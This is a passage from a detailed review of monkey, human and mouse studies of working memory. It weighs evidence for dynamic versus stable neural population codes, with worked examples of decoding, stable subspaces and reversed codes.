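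They then removed the 64 best neurons for one window and trained and tested new decoders on the remaining 192 in every window. Accuracy fell in the window they had used to rank the neurons and hardly changed in the others. They concluded that different neurons carry the category at different times.

The test itself produces part of that fall. Noise in the ranking window exaggerates some neurons' preferences and hides others', so removing the top-ranked neurons leaves a disproportionate number whose preferences were hidden. This worsens the weights of a decoder trained in the same window, but not of one trained in another window, where the noise is different. Suppose the code were stable, with all 256 neurons carrying the same weak signal throughout the trial, with equal independent noise, and together giving an accuracy of 67%. With 56 training trials per category, roughly what the experiment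 allowed, removing the top 64 neurons would reduce accuracy to about 61% in the ranking window and 65% in all the others.

But a code spread that evenly would not fit into a few neurons. Its 16 best neurons would give only about 58% accuracy, whereas the 16 best in the recordings did nearly as well as the whole population. If the same few neurons had held most of the information throughout, removing the top 64 should have lowered accuracy everywhere. The two findings together are therefore much stronger evidence that the informative neurons changed over time than the removal test alone.

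Single neurons pointed the same way. The most informative ones were mostly selective for short periods, and two inferior temporal neurons peaked at different moments while the same picture stayed on the screen. (These were hand-picked examples, chosen for their peaks.)

Meyers (2011), in *Using neural population decoding to understand high level visual processing*, repeated the cross-time analysis on recordings by Roy and colleagues, whose monkeys switched between two ways of grouping similar pictures. The code was again dynamic, though the category information here included visual features. Meyers also tested how much information a downstream area with fixed weights would lose, by training one decoder on each neuron's average firing over the two seconds after the first picture appeared. It did 80% as well as the separately trained decoders in the inferior temporal cortex and 76% as well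 in the prefrontal cortex. The changing patterns therefore still had something in common that fixed weights could use, much like the stable subspaces later found in similar recordings. Meyers could also decode the time since the trial began, which is the kind of signal a downstream area would need if it had to change its weights over time.

### Neurons from different days treated as one population

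Most of these neurons were never recorded together, so Meyers and colleagues combined them into pseudo-populations. To make one artificial trial for, say, a picture that is 80% cat, they took neuron 1's response from a random trial with that picture, neuron 2's response from another trial with the same picture, perhaps weeks apart, and so on up to neuron 256. They used only neurons with at least five trials of every picture, which left 283 in the inferior temporal cortex and 332 in the prefrontal cortex. They repeated the procedure 50 times with new random choices of neurons and trials.

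Pooling removes the noise that neurons share, so the measured decoding accuracy can be too high or too low. Meyers and colleagues replied that they were comparing accuracy across times and brain areas, so an error in its absolute level should not matter much.

Pooling is easier to defend for the temporal generalization matrix. Each neuron's mean firing for cats and for dogs is the same whichever trials the researcher combines, so pooling doesn't change the difference between the cat and dog patterns at any time, or the angle between the differences at any two times. It changes only the noise covariance, by removing the noise correlations between neurons. A shift in those correlations during the trial therefore cannot be mistaken for a dynamic code in a pseudo-population.

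Losing the timing of events within single trials is more serious. Suppose that on every trial the memory jumps once from neuron A to neuron B, at an unpredictable moment. Averaged over trials, A gradually fades as B takes over, and the matrix shows a slow drift that never occurred on any trial. Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018) argue in *Working Memory* that nearly all the evidence for persistent firing comes from averages, while activity on single trials often arrives in sparse bursts. The same criticism applies to a smooth succession of patterns pieced together from different days.

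Pooling neurons from two monkeys could even make the code appear dynamic. If one monkey's recorded neurons carried the category only early in the delay, and the other's only late, the matrix for each animal would have a single patch. The pooled matrix would show information throughout the delay but no transfer between its two halves, even though neither set of neurons held the information throughout. A separate matrix for each monkey would reveal this, and simultaneous recordings would remove the problem.

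So using a pseudo-population only slightly weakens the claim that the average pattern changes direction. It is a bigger problem for the claim that small groups of neurons carry the category one after another, because that claim is about what happens within one brain on one trial.

### From the cue to a quiet state

Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, found a code that changed at first and then became stable. Two monkeys had learned three pairs of pictures. Each trial began with one picture from a pair, the cue, shown for half a second, and its partner was the target. Up to three other pictures could appear before the target, with gaps of 400 to 800 milliseconds, and the monkey had to ignore them. These were either targets from the other pairs or a neutral picture that was never a target. When the target disappeared, the monkey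 had to look at where it had been. The same picture could therefore require an eye movement after one cue but not after another.

Stokes and colleagues recorded 627 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and treated their firing rates as one point in a space with 627 axes. Starting about 50 milliseconds after the cue appeared, the point followed a different path for each of the three cues. The paths were farthest apart at about 230 milliseconds, then moved closer together but stayed distinct. The point's speed peaked at about 60 and again at about 110 milliseconds, and returned to its pre-cue level by 400 milliseconds.

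To compare times, the researchers correlated pattern differences from separate halves of the trials, in 50-millisecond windows. The pattern from 100–150 milliseconds identified the cue only between about 100 and 200 milliseconds. The pattern from 200–250 milliseconds worked from about 150 to 300, but failed before the cue disappeared. The pattern from 400–450 milliseconds continued to work into the delay. A lack of information doesn't explain why the earlier patterns failed, because decoding within a single window peaked at about 230 milliseconds and stayed fairly level afterwards.

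By the time the cue disappeared, average firing had largely returned to its resting level. A decoder could still identify which cue the monkey had seen, but the firing pattern no longer resembled the response to the cue, and it didn't resemble the later response to the target either. This counts against the idea that the monkey was holding in mind a lingering response to the cue or an early version of the response to the expected target. After one non-target picture, the difference between cues was smaller but still significant, and after two it was borderline (p = 0.056).

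Stokes and colleagues propose that such a state sets how the network will respond to the next input. Their best evidence comes from the neutral picture, which was the same after every cue and always required the same behaviour. The prefrontal response to it still depended on which cue had come before, and that cue could be decoded more reliably from this response than from the low activity during the delay.

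About 90 milliseconds after a picture that could be a target appeared, neural activity began to distinguish which picture it was, whether or not it was the target on that trial. From about 140 milliseconds, activity also distinguished targets from non-targets in a way that generalized across pictures, and this distinction eventually dominated. The researchers proposed that the cue had prepared the network so that the same picture led to a "go" state on some trials and a "no-go" state on others.

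### Memory in temporary connection changes

They favour short-term synaptic plasticity as the mechanism, a temporary change in the strength of connections between recently active neurons. Suppose a connection normally turns an input of 10 into a response of 10, and firing after cue 1 strengthens it by half. With no input, the response is zero after every cue, so a recording of firing can't be used to tell which cue the monkey saw. When the next picture supplies an input of 10, the response is 15 after cue 1 and 10 after the others. Stokes compares this to sonar, where a ping reveals the shape of something hidden.

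This idea, called "activity-silent" memory, is separate from dynamic coding, because a silent memory may leave nothing in the firing to decode, whereas a dynamic code is always visible there. Stokes links the two through changes in the connections between neurons. Each pattern of activity alters some connections, the altered connections shape the next pattern, and that pattern alters the connections again. Even a constant input would then produce a changing pattern of activity, so a perfectly static code would need explaining in such a network.

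Supporters of the theory also think it fits the purpose of short-term memory, which is to help the monkey react correctly to whatever comes next, not to keep an image of the cue. If the network's connections already favour the right reaction, no separate comparison is needed. A memory in the connections may also be harder for new pictures to disturb, since it is not in the same format as the responses to them. Storing it this way would also save a good deal of energy, because neurons would fire only now and then. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and Stokes cites estimates that spikes account for 47% of that and the effects of one transmitter, glutamate, on the receiving neurons account for 34%.

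In the original model, the connection changes last for about two seconds, but the delays in the classic eye-movement task lasted three to five, so Stokes suggests that activity must refresh longer memories from time to time. Direct tests are hard because researchers have to infer the strength of a connection from the spikes of the two cells it joins, and in one rodent study only 1–2% of recorded pairs had a measurable direct connection. That study found that effective connections changed during a memory task in a maze, but Stokes says that comparable evidence from the monkey prefrontal cortex would need large-scale recordings.

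The neutral picture doesn't settle the matter either, because the delay activity already differed between cues and a nonlinear response could have magnified that difference without any change in connections. If a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second after cue 1 and 4 after cue 2, and the picture triples its rate, the gap grows from 1 to 3. Stokes and colleagues themselves list shifts in baseline activity, membrane voltage and synchrony as possible alternatives. Mozumder and colleagues point out that monkeys make more errors on trials with weaker persistent firing, which is hard to reconcile with a memory that needs no firing. A supporter could answer that the firing helps to prepare the response while the connections hold the memory.

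### Processing stages or storage

Neither experiment proves that the brain holds memories in a moving pattern. After a picture appears, the brain has to register its features, work out what it means for the task and put the result into a form that will last. A different pattern at each of these stages would produce a diagonal band, even if the memory itself were stable. The results of Stokes and colleagues fit this explanation well, because activity changed quickly while the cue was on the screen and was steady afterwards.

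Spaak and colleagues found much the same in the classic eye-movement task. Coding was highly dynamic while the monkeys processed the cue, early in the delay and during the response, but decoders transferred well across the later part of the delay. One possible explanation they give for the dynamic coding is a rapid cascade of activity after the cue. But they also found that some neurons changed their selectivity over longer periods, which a brief cascade can't explain.

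The processing stages may themselves be part of storing the memory. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* proposes that the early patterns efficiently load information into a network that later holds it steadily. Consider a hypothetical network of two neurons, in which neuron B sustains its own firing, while neuron A's firing fades quickly but strongly excites B. A brief input of 1 unit to B leaves B raised by 1 unit. If the connection is strong enough, the same input to A leaves B raised by 3. The best way to store something in B is therefore to stimulate A, so the pattern starts along A's axis and ends along B's, at a right angle to the first. This account also covers tasks in which the monkey can't plan its movement during the delay. A simpler explanation, that the pattern changes as the remembered location turns into a planned eye movement, would not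 apply to the cat and dog task.

The timing of the cat-and-dog task makes it hard to separate storage from the processing before it and the preparation after it. The delay lasted exactly one second, so activity early in the delay could still reflect processing of the first picture. Information about the first picture's category also rose again just before the second picture appeared, which Meyers and colleagues interpret as preparation. That leaves perhaps half a second of storage alone, when decoding was weakest. A longer delay of unpredictable length would better test whether the pattern keeps changing while the monkey is only remembering.

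*Dynamic population coding and its relationship to working memory* (Meyers, 2018) reviewed a decade of such work and found both sustained and dynamic codes during delays, in the prefrontal cortex and elsewhere, but no definitive evidence that memory depends on the dynamic ones. Both kinds of code can occur in the same neurons. In *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving*, monkeys worked through sequences of two targets. After a monkey completed the trial for the first target, its prefrontal neurons carried the second target's location in a nearly constant pattern until the monkey responded to it. Over the same period, the population also carried the first target's location, but in patterns that kept changing.

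## A stable readout among changing neurons in working memory

The sum of two neurons that fire in turn can stay constant, as in the cat and dog example. Adding a third neuron shows how much else can change without disturbing that sum. Suppose a monkey has to remember whether a target appeared on the left or the right, and the neurons fire at these average rates, in spikes per second:

| Part of the delay | Neuron 1: left / right | Neuron 2: left / right | Neuron 3: left / right | Neurons 1 + 2: left / right |
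|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 12 / 4 |
| Middle | 6 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 4 |
| Late | 2 / 2 | 10 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 12 / 4 |

A readout with weights (1, 1, 0) adds the activity of neurons 1 and 2 and leaves out neuron 3. Its output is 12 for left and 4 for right throughout the delay, while the difference between the left and right patterns rotates 90 degrees, from (8, 0, 0) through (4, 4, 0) to (0, 8, 0).

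The output stays the same when firing shifts between neurons 1 and 2, with one gaining as much as the other loses, and when neuron 3's firing changes by any amount. These changes lie along (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which, together with all their combinations, make up the null space of the readout. The remaining direction, (1, 1, 0), is the stable subspace.

Keeping the output steady can reduce accuracy. If each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second, a decoder trained early in the delay has an AUC of 0.92 early, 0.76 in the middle and 0.50 late. The fixed sum has an AUC of 0.84 at all three times. It does worse than the early decoder at the early time because it also adds the noise of a neuron that carries no information then. The loss grows with the number of patterns. If ten separate groups of neurons carried the information in turn, the fixed sum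 would have an AUC of only 0.67.

So most changing codes, though not reversed ones, have some fixed readout, and the interesting question is how much of the information it keeps.

### Two memory tasks and one fixed subspace

Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2017), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, looked for a stable subspace in two older sets of recordings from the prefrontal cortex. In one, two monkeys remembered which of eight locations a target had appeared in, then looked there. In the other, two different monkeys felt a vibration on the finger at one of seven frequencies, from 10 to 34 hertz, and later judged whether a second vibration was faster or slower. Both tasks had a half-second cue and a three-second delay. The recordings covered 645 neurons in the location task and 479 in the vibration task, none selected for its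 response to the remembered item.

The firing patterns changed so much that the pattern at the end of the delay resembled the pattern early in the delay no more than it resembled the one before the cue. However, this comparison used whole firing patterns, not pattern differences, so it also includes changes like those of neuron 3 in the example, whose firing changes over time but is the same for left and right.

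To find the subspace, Murray and colleagues averaged each neuron's firing over the middle 2.5 seconds of the delay, separately for each remembered item. This gave one point for each of the eight locations or seven frequencies. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points spread out most. They kept two directions for location, since a place on a screen has two coordinates, and one for frequency. In the three-neuron example, averaging over the delay gives a pattern difference of (4, 4, 0), so the same method would find the readout (1, 1, 0).

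The two directions captured 68% of the variance between locations, and the single direction captured 60% of the variance between frequencies. These are percentages of the variance in time-averaged activity, and averaging removes much of what changes over time. In the three-neuron example, the method would capture 100% of the variance in time-averaged activity, but only half of the variance early and late in the delay.

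Murray and colleagues made a more telling comparison, between the fixed subspace and subspaces fitted separately to each 250-millisecond window of activity. The fixed subspace captured about as much variance between items as the window-specific ones during the delay, but much less during the cue. They infer that a sensory pattern and a memory pattern are both present while the monkey perceives the cue, and that the sensory pattern then fades. When a window-specific subspace was tested on activity more than half a second from its window, it captured less variance than the fixed one. The results for decoding accuracy were similar, except that the window-specific subspaces kept their advantage into the early delay.

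The two directions of the fixed subspace corresponded roughly to horizontal and vertical position. Within it, the representations of the eight locations moved little during the delay and stayed apart, except for the three leftmost, which overlapped and could be separated only with additional directions. The representations of the frequencies lined up in order, and the gaps between them gradually widened.

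The comparison slightly favours the fixed subspace. Murray and colleagues trained both kinds of subspace on a quarter of a second of data, but the fixed one's data came from 250 one-millisecond slices spread over the delay, while the fresh one's came from a single continuous period. Slow fluctuations in firing average out better over the spread-out slices. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the fixed subspace sometimes did better.

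### The case for fixed weights

A downstream area that had to change its weights over time would have particular trouble when the delay varies, because the weights needed at the end would be unpredictable. Both of Murray and colleagues' tasks had a fixed delay, so the monkeys could have managed with weights suited only to the final moment, even if the code had changed before then. The code was fairly stable anyway, which suggests that the stability wasn't just a response to task demands.

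A stable subspace is also of little use unless a downstream area can learn to read it. Murray and colleagues chose principal component analysis partly for this reason. Theoretical work has shown that a neuron can learn weights along the directions in which its input varies most through Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it fire together. Other methods use the time of each measurement to search for the most stable directions. Nobody knows of a plausible biological learning rule that would do the same, and these methods can find apparently stable coding even in networks whose code keeps changing.

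But a fixed readout isn't always an advantage. Spaak and colleagues point out that an area might need the information during only one part of a trial. With readout weights suited to that part, it could avoid receiving the information at other times. Similarly, while a monkey prepares a movement, much of the activity in its motor cortex cancels out in the connections to the muscles, so the monkey can prepare without moving. Spaak and colleagues speculate that the prefrontal cortex could likewise transform a memory internally without disturbing the areas it projects to.

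### Which circuits fit

Murray and colleagues ran the same analyses on four simulated networks:

- In an attractor network, a version of Goldman-Rakic's circuit, the memory was stable, but firing hardly changed during the delay.
- In a feedforward chain, each group of neurons excites the next. Firing changed strongly, but so did the memory pattern within the fixed subspace.
- In a network with strong random connections, firing wanders chaotically from a starting point set by the cue. The memory pattern again failed to stay put.
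- In a "stable subspace" network, one part of the activity holds steady while the rest changes. This was the only one that reproduced both features of the recordings.

The last network works by a simple piece of algebra. Let r be the list of firing rates, J the table of connection strengths, τ the time over which a neuron's firing would fade by itself, and u the input from outside. The rates follow

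τ dr/dt = −r + Jr + u

Now choose connections such that, for some set of weights w, the weighted sum of Jr always equals the weighted sum of r. Multiplying the equation by w gives

τ d(w·r)/dt = −w·r + w·r + w·u = w·u

When the cue disappears, u becomes zero and the sum w·r stops changing, no matter how much firing moves from neuron to neuron. In the three-neuron example, neuron 1 could excite neuron 2, and neuron 2 could excite itself, each with a strength of 1. The extra firing then fades from neuron 1 at exactly the rate it builds up in neuron 2.

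The balance has to be fairly exact. If the connections returned only 95% of the sum, the sum would decay with a time constant of τ/0.05, which is two seconds when τ is 100 milliseconds. Only 22% of the memory would then remain after a three-second delay.

Murray and colleagues built this network after seeing the recordings and gave it the properties they had found in them, so its success shows that such a circuit is possible but not that the prefrontal cortex contains one. Their attractor network received no changing input during the delay, but real prefrontal neurons receive input about much besides the memory, and such input could make an attractor network's firing change too.

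### Neurons that take turns and neurons that switch

A pattern difference can rotate because different neurons take turns being active, each keeping its preference for left or right, or because single neurons change their preference. If neurons only take turns, a fixed readout for two items can always be built by giving every neuron that prefers left a weight of 1 and every neuron that prefers right a weight of −1. Whichever neurons are active then push the sum in the correct direction. Only neurons that change their preference can push it in the wrong direction.

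Spaak and colleagues looked for both causes in three versions of the eye-movement task. Two monkeys took part in experiment 1 and another two in experiments 2 and 3.

| Experiment | Locations | Delay | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 seconds | 698 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 to 8.1 seconds, unpredictable | 139 |
| 3, with an attention task at the same time | 5 | 0.5 to 8.1 seconds, unpredictable | 101 |

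The early dynamic code appeared in all three experiments. A stable code replaced it about 1 second after the cue appeared in experiment 1, and after about 0.8 seconds in experiment 2. Spaak and colleagues report a dynamic code during the response only for experiment 1. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* (2025) found a similar change in recordings of 1,216 neurons. Its decoders for a chosen goal transferred well until about 200 milliseconds after the signal to respond, and poorly after that.

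In experiment 1, where the monkeys could predict when the delay would end, average firing stayed raised during the delay. In experiment 2, average firing during the delay was no higher than before the cue, yet the location could still be decoded from a stable pattern. So a stable code doesn't require a rise in the population's average firing.

Spaak and colleagues counted a neuron as switching between two times only if it distinguished the locations at both times and its preferred location moved by more than the spacing between neighbouring cues. In experiment 1, 83 of 324 selective neurons (26%) switched at some point in the trial, but only 10 of 189 (5%) switched within the delay, the rate the researchers expected by chance. In experiment 2, 13 of 73 (18%) switched within the delay, mostly in its first 0.6 seconds. Experiment 2 used eight locations instead of four, which makes smaller changes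 of preference easier to detect. These figures suggest that a fixed readout should work well late in the delay and perform poorly mainly when applied across different parts of the trial.

There was also good evidence that neurons became active in sequence. The researchers split the trials in half and measured when each neuron active during the cue fired most. These times correlated between the two halves at 0.66 in experiment 1 and 0.70 in experiment 2, so the neurons became active in largely the same order in both halves.

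To weigh the two causes, Spaak and colleagues simulated the population from each neuron's average firing. In a second simulation, they gave each neuron the same location preferences throughout the trial and let only the strength of its response vary. Decoding now fell off less steeply with the distance between training and testing times, but it still fell substantially. Switching therefore explains part of the dynamic code, and they attribute the rest to neurons becoming active at different times. (Simply deleting the switching neurons would have been misleading. It would also have removed information from the diagonal, which makes the drop away from it look smaller.)

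The layout of the locations in the population's responses changed much less over time than the response patterns themselves. For experiment 2, the researchers measured the distance between the population's responses to the two locations in each of the 28 pairs. The distances during the cue correlated at 0.91 with the distances measured from 1 to 1.4 seconds, and the layout stayed similar across the trial. At both times, locations close together on the screen produced patterns that were similar to each other.

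But a constant layout reveals little about which weights a downstream area could use. Two separate groups of neurons would give a similar layout if each responded smoothly to location. The correlation would also be perfect even if every distance halved. In the three-neuron example, left and right are 8 spikes per second apart both early and late, yet a decoder trained early fails late. The constant layout shows that the neurons kept the spatial relations between the locations, but a decoder with fixed weights may still be unable to read the code.

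### Searching for a subspace that survives a distractor

Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, made the test harder by adding a distractor while the memory was being held. Two monkeys saw a red target for 300 milliseconds and waited one second. A green distractor then appeared somewhere else for 300 milliseconds, and after another second the monkeys had to look where the target had been. Decoders trained on activity from before or after the distractor did worse when tested on the other period. The researchers used Murray and colleagues' method to find a subspace that was stable before the distractor, but the code in that subspace also changed afterwards.

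So they searched for a better one. They reduced the activity of 244 prefrontal neurons to 58 dimensions, which kept 90% of the variance, and had a computer look for a table of weights U that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖U(D₁ − D₂)‖ − (β/2) ( ‖UD₁ᵃᵛ‖ + ‖UD₂ᵃᵛ‖ )

D₁ and D₂ contain the responses to seven target locations in the last half-second of each delay, and "av" marks the same responses with their mean subtracted. The double bars denote the size of a matrix. The first term is small if each location ends up in the same place in the subspace before and after the distractor. The terms in brackets help keep the locations apart. Without them, the optimization could set every weight to zero. The researchers set β to 0.1 and used an eight-dimensional subspace.

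Within this subspace, a decoder identified the correct one of seven locations with 68% accuracy before the distractor and 70% after it, compared with 70% and 71% in all 58 dimensions. Chance is about 14%. Transfer between the delays was no longer significantly worse than decoding within a delay (p ≈ 0.17 in one direction and 0.08 in the other), but some loss may well have remained, given the p-value of 0.08.

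The average response to each of the seven locations shifts between the two delays, and these seven shifts span at most seven dimensions. The average responses therefore match exactly in at least 51 of the 58 dimensions, whatever the data. A search can always find directions without change, so the result is informative only if those directions still separate the locations.

A single readout will often work both before and after the distractor, even if the two codes are unrelated. Suppose the difference between the activity patterns for two locations has the same length before and after the distractor but changes direction by an angle θ, with equal, independent noise. The best readout that works equally well in both delays keeps cos(θ/2) of the separation that each delay's own decoder achieves. For completely unrelated patterns, θ is 90 degrees and the readout keeps 71%.

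Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore shuffled the locations in the second delay relative to the first, so that the search had to match, for example, "top left" before the distractor with "bottom right" after it. With only two locations, shuffling swaps them, and the best readout keeps sin(θ/2) of the separation. For unrelated patterns that is 71% again, so shuffling makes no difference. For patterns 53 degrees apart, the readout keeps 89% with the true labels and 45% with the swapped ones. If the search works with true labels and fails with shuffled ones, the two codes must overlap and have matching layouts.

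With shuffled locations, the search found only a subspace that held little information and in which the code still changed. The researchers also fitted a subspace to four of the seven locations and found that it was stable for the other three. Flexible fitting would be unlikely to produce that result, because a subspace chosen to cancel the shifts for four locations wouldn't also cancel unrelated shifts for the other three. The original subspace was also stable while the distractor was on the screen and in the half-second after it, although the search had used neither period. It was not stable during the target or the first half-second of the first delay, which fits the settling time of about 0.8 seconds in Spaak and colleagues' experiment 2.

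Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute the result to the activity patterns for different locations moving roughly in parallel. If every pattern shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the differences between locations don't change, and the subspace only has to exclude that direction. A decoder with fixed thresholds can still lose accuracy, which is why AUC is the safer score. Some of the loss after the distractor may therefore reflect a common shift rather than a changed code. But a common shift can't explain all of it, because many neurons responded differently to the locations after the distractor. The search also found a stable subspace in a population of only these neurons.

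It is unclear whether the monkeys' brains use this subspace. It held less information on trials the monkeys got wrong, but so did the rest of the activity, and the two drops did not differ significantly. Parthasarathy and colleagues say a direct test would have to alter prefrontal activity inside or outside the subspace and measure the effect downstream, which they thought impossible with the stimulation methods of the time.

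They also reached a different conclusion about attractor networks than Murray and colleagues did. During the distractor, they gave ten randomly chosen units in an 80-unit attractor network an extra input unrelated to the memory. The network then reproduced the change of code, the stable subspace and the neurons with changed responses. Murray and colleagues' linear network produced too few of those neurons. Together, the two studies are evidence against an attractor network that receives no other changing input, but not against attractor networks in general.

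### Fast and slow neurons

Some neurons may contribute more to the stable part of the code than others. Wasmuht, Spaak and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic neuronal dynamics predict distinct functional roles during working memory*, measured how quickly each neuron's firing fluctuated while two monkeys looked at a dot before the trial began. A neuron has a long intrinsic timescale if its firing rate, when unusually high, tends to stay high for some time. The monkeys then saw two to five coloured squares for 800 milliseconds and, after a delay of 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, had to find the one that had changed colour.

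The researchers divided 265 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex by timescale into a slow half and a fast half. In the slow half, the patterns for the remembered items transferred across the whole trial. In the fast half, transfer fell to chance between the squares' presentation and the delay, and within the delay. Fast neurons, however, tended to become informative sooner. Among neurons that became informative in the first 200 milliseconds, timescale and onset time correlated at 0.36.

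Slow neurons also carried more information during the delay, and a stronger signal raises scores away from the diagonal too, so stability alone doesn't explain the difference between the two grids. But a lack of information can't fully explain why the fast neurons transferred poorly. Wasmuht and colleagues compared the time course of each neuron's firing over 200-millisecond stretches, and for part of the delay the fast neurons' time courses distinguished the items better than the slow neurons' did (p = 0.017). Timescales vary continuously, so "fast" and "slow" are two ends of a range rather than two types of cell.

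### Distraction in the human visual cortex

In people, the evidence comes mostly from fMRI. Degutis and colleagues reanalysed recordings by Rademaker and colleagues of six volunteers, who remembered the orientation of a striped pattern for 13 seconds and then turned a bar to match it. For 11 of those seconds, the screen showed visual noise, another striped pattern or nothing, depending on the trial. Each volunteer completed 108 trials of each kind.

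In the first version of the study, decoders transferred well across most of the delay in all three conditions. Matrix cells that met the strict rule for a dynamic code mostly involved the beginning (4 to 8 seconds) or the end (14.4 to 16.8 seconds). Because the blood signal lags by several seconds, the early readings probably still include the response to seeing the pattern, and the late ones may include the response to the bar. The primary visual cortex was an exception, because its code also changed in the middle of the delay when visual noise was on the screen.

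Degutis and colleagues also compared the plane that best separated the remembered orientations with the plane that best separated the distracting ones. The angle between them was larger than the angle between two estimates of the same plane (p = 0.03, one-tailed). This difference could let a readout favour the memory over what is on the screen, but the evidence is weak because there were only six volunteers. Xu (2024), in *The human posterior parietal cortices orthogonalize the representation of different streams*, found a similar arrangement in the parietal cortex. The patterns for targets and distractors were at right angles to each other, and so were the patterns for two targets remembered at the same time.

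The journal *eLife* published the first version with an assessment calling the study "useful" but its evidence for dynamic codes "incomplete". The journal noted that the researchers had analysed only part of the original data, that the signs of dynamic coding were modest, and that differences in signal-to-noise ratio might have affected them. The final version covers two experiments, and the simulations with added noise described earlier address the last objection.

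*Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* (2026) also found a dynamic code in the human visual cortex, whether people remembered one orientation or two. There was less sign of it in the parietal cortex and none in the superior precentral sulcus, towards the back of the frontal lobe. This last region matters because, as Curtis and Sprague explain, it is where human brain activity persists during simple spatial memory tasks. Damage there impairs memory for locations, while damage further forward, in the area that best matches the one usually recorded in monkeys, does not. But when people remembered two orientations, decoders for the precentral sulcus transferred only between neighbouring moments late in the delay, possibly because the data were too weak. Finding no sign of a dynamic code there is therefore poor evidence that the code was stable.

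## Codes that reverse or rotate between perception and memory

A transferred decoder sometimes scores well below chance because it consistently ranks the classes in the wrong order. In *High temporal resolution decoding of object position and category*, Carlson, Hogendoorn and colleagues (2011) recorded MEG while volunteers looked at objects in different parts of the visual field. According to King and Dehaene, a decoder trained on the image's position just after it appeared predicted the wrong position when the image disappeared.

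A loss of information can't explain the below-chance score, because it would only bring the score down to chance. The position still affected brain activity when the image disappeared, but part of the difference between the patterns had reversed. King and Dehaene cite three other studies with similar unexplained dips. The cause matters for the debate over stable codes, because no fixed readout can decode correctly both before and after a code fully reverses.

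### A reversed memory in the monkey prefrontal cortex

In *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018) found a reversal in the firing of single neurons. Two monkeys looked at the centre of a screen for one second and then saw two cues, each lasting half a second and followed by a one-second delay. One cue marked one of 24 locations, which the monkey had to remember and look at after the final delay. The other was a picture showing which of five amounts of reward the monkey would get for a correct response. The cues came in either order.

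The researchers had recordings from four regions: 139 neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, 205 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 152 in the orbitofrontal cortex and 198 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They merged the 24 locations into eight. The location stayed decodable across the delays only in the ventrolateral region.

They then measured each neuron's intrinsic timescale, much as Wasmuht and colleagues did. They counted its spikes in 50-millisecond bins during the second before the first cue, and fitted this curve to the correlation between bins separated by a time lag:

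R(lag) = A [ exp(−lag/τ) + B ]

The time constant τ is the lag at which the decaying part of the correlation has fallen to 37% of its starting value. The fit was usable for 111 of the 139 ventrolateral neurons, and the researchers split these at the median τ into a slow half and a fast half. The two halves carried similar amounts of information about the location cue while it was on the screen, but the slow half carried more after it disappeared.

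To look for reversals, they correlated pattern differences between times, as Spaak and colleagues did. With eight locations, decoding accuracy would hardly have shown a reversal, because it can fall only from chance (12.5%) to zero, whereas a correlation can fall to −1.

In the slow half, the pattern differences correlated positively with one another throughout the first delay, so the memory code was stable. But the differences during the delay correlated negatively with those from the cue period (p < 0.0001 for both). In the fast half, the code kept changing. None of the other three regions showed this reversal, not even the anterior cingulate cortex, where time constants were longest.

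The reversal doesn't show up in raw firing rates. Suppose one neuron fires at 31 spikes per second for left and 29 for right during the cue, and another at 9 for left and 11 for right. If both preferences flip in the delay, the activity for left changes only from (31, 9) to (29, 11), but the difference between left and right changes from (2, −2) to (−2, 2). Cavanagh and colleagues found that raw firing patterns in the cue period and the delay correlated positively, but the correlation became negative once they subtracted each neuron's mean across locations.

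Calling this a reversal overstates the change, though. When the researchers projected activity from the cue period onto the two main directions of the delay activity, the locations appeared in the opposite arrangement. But the subspace fitted to the delay captured only a small proportion of the variance between locations during the cue. An exactly reversed pattern lies on the same line as the original, so the subspace would have captured nearly all of it. With two classes, the proportion captured is cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the pattern differences. For example, a proportion of 12% with a negative correlation would mean an angle of about 110 degrees. Most of the cue pattern was therefore unrelated to the memory pattern, and a smaller part was its opposite.

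Nor is a reversal typical of slow prefrontal neurons in general, since those in Wasmuht and colleagues' colour task showed none.

### The reward cue and the remembered location

When the location came first, the reward picture appeared while the monkey was remembering the location. Information about the location then dropped sharply, even though the analysis included only correct trials. Many neurons that had coded location began to code reward. Of the 62 ventrolateral neurons selective for location during its cue, only 11 (18%) coded location and not reward at the end of the second delay. The first delay's pattern transferred only weakly, and not significantly, to the second.

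The green distractor in Parthasarathy and colleagues' experiment also changed the code, but left much more of the information intact. Cavanagh and colleagues suggest that relevance explains the difference, since the monkeys could ignore the green square but cared about the reward. They also note that if their trials had ended after the first delay, their results would have agreed well with earlier reports of a stable memory code. Nothing new appeared during the delay in those earlier experiments, so the remembered item was also the last thing the monkey had attended to.

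Cavanagh and colleagues also trained decoders on trials that showed the location cue first and tested them on trials that showed the reward cue first. The decoders generalized across the two orders during the location cue and the delay just after it. They failed in the second delay, even though by then the monkeys had seen the same two cues in either order and were preparing the same eye movement. A downstream area would have needed different weights for each order. The monkeys may have relied on the weak information that remained, on temporary changes in connections, or on areas that were already preparing the eye movement.

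### Chords that overwrite earlier chords

Storing a memory in a different pattern from new input could prevent this kind of interference. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, studied this in the auditory cortex of mice. The mice heard 1,500 four-chord sequences a day for four days, without doing a task. Each sequence began with chords A and B or with chords X and Y. On 68% of trials, C followed A and B, or Z (which the paper calls "C-star") followed X and Y. On 20%, C and Z were swapped, and on the rest, the third chord was a mixture of C and Z. The fourth chord was always the same.

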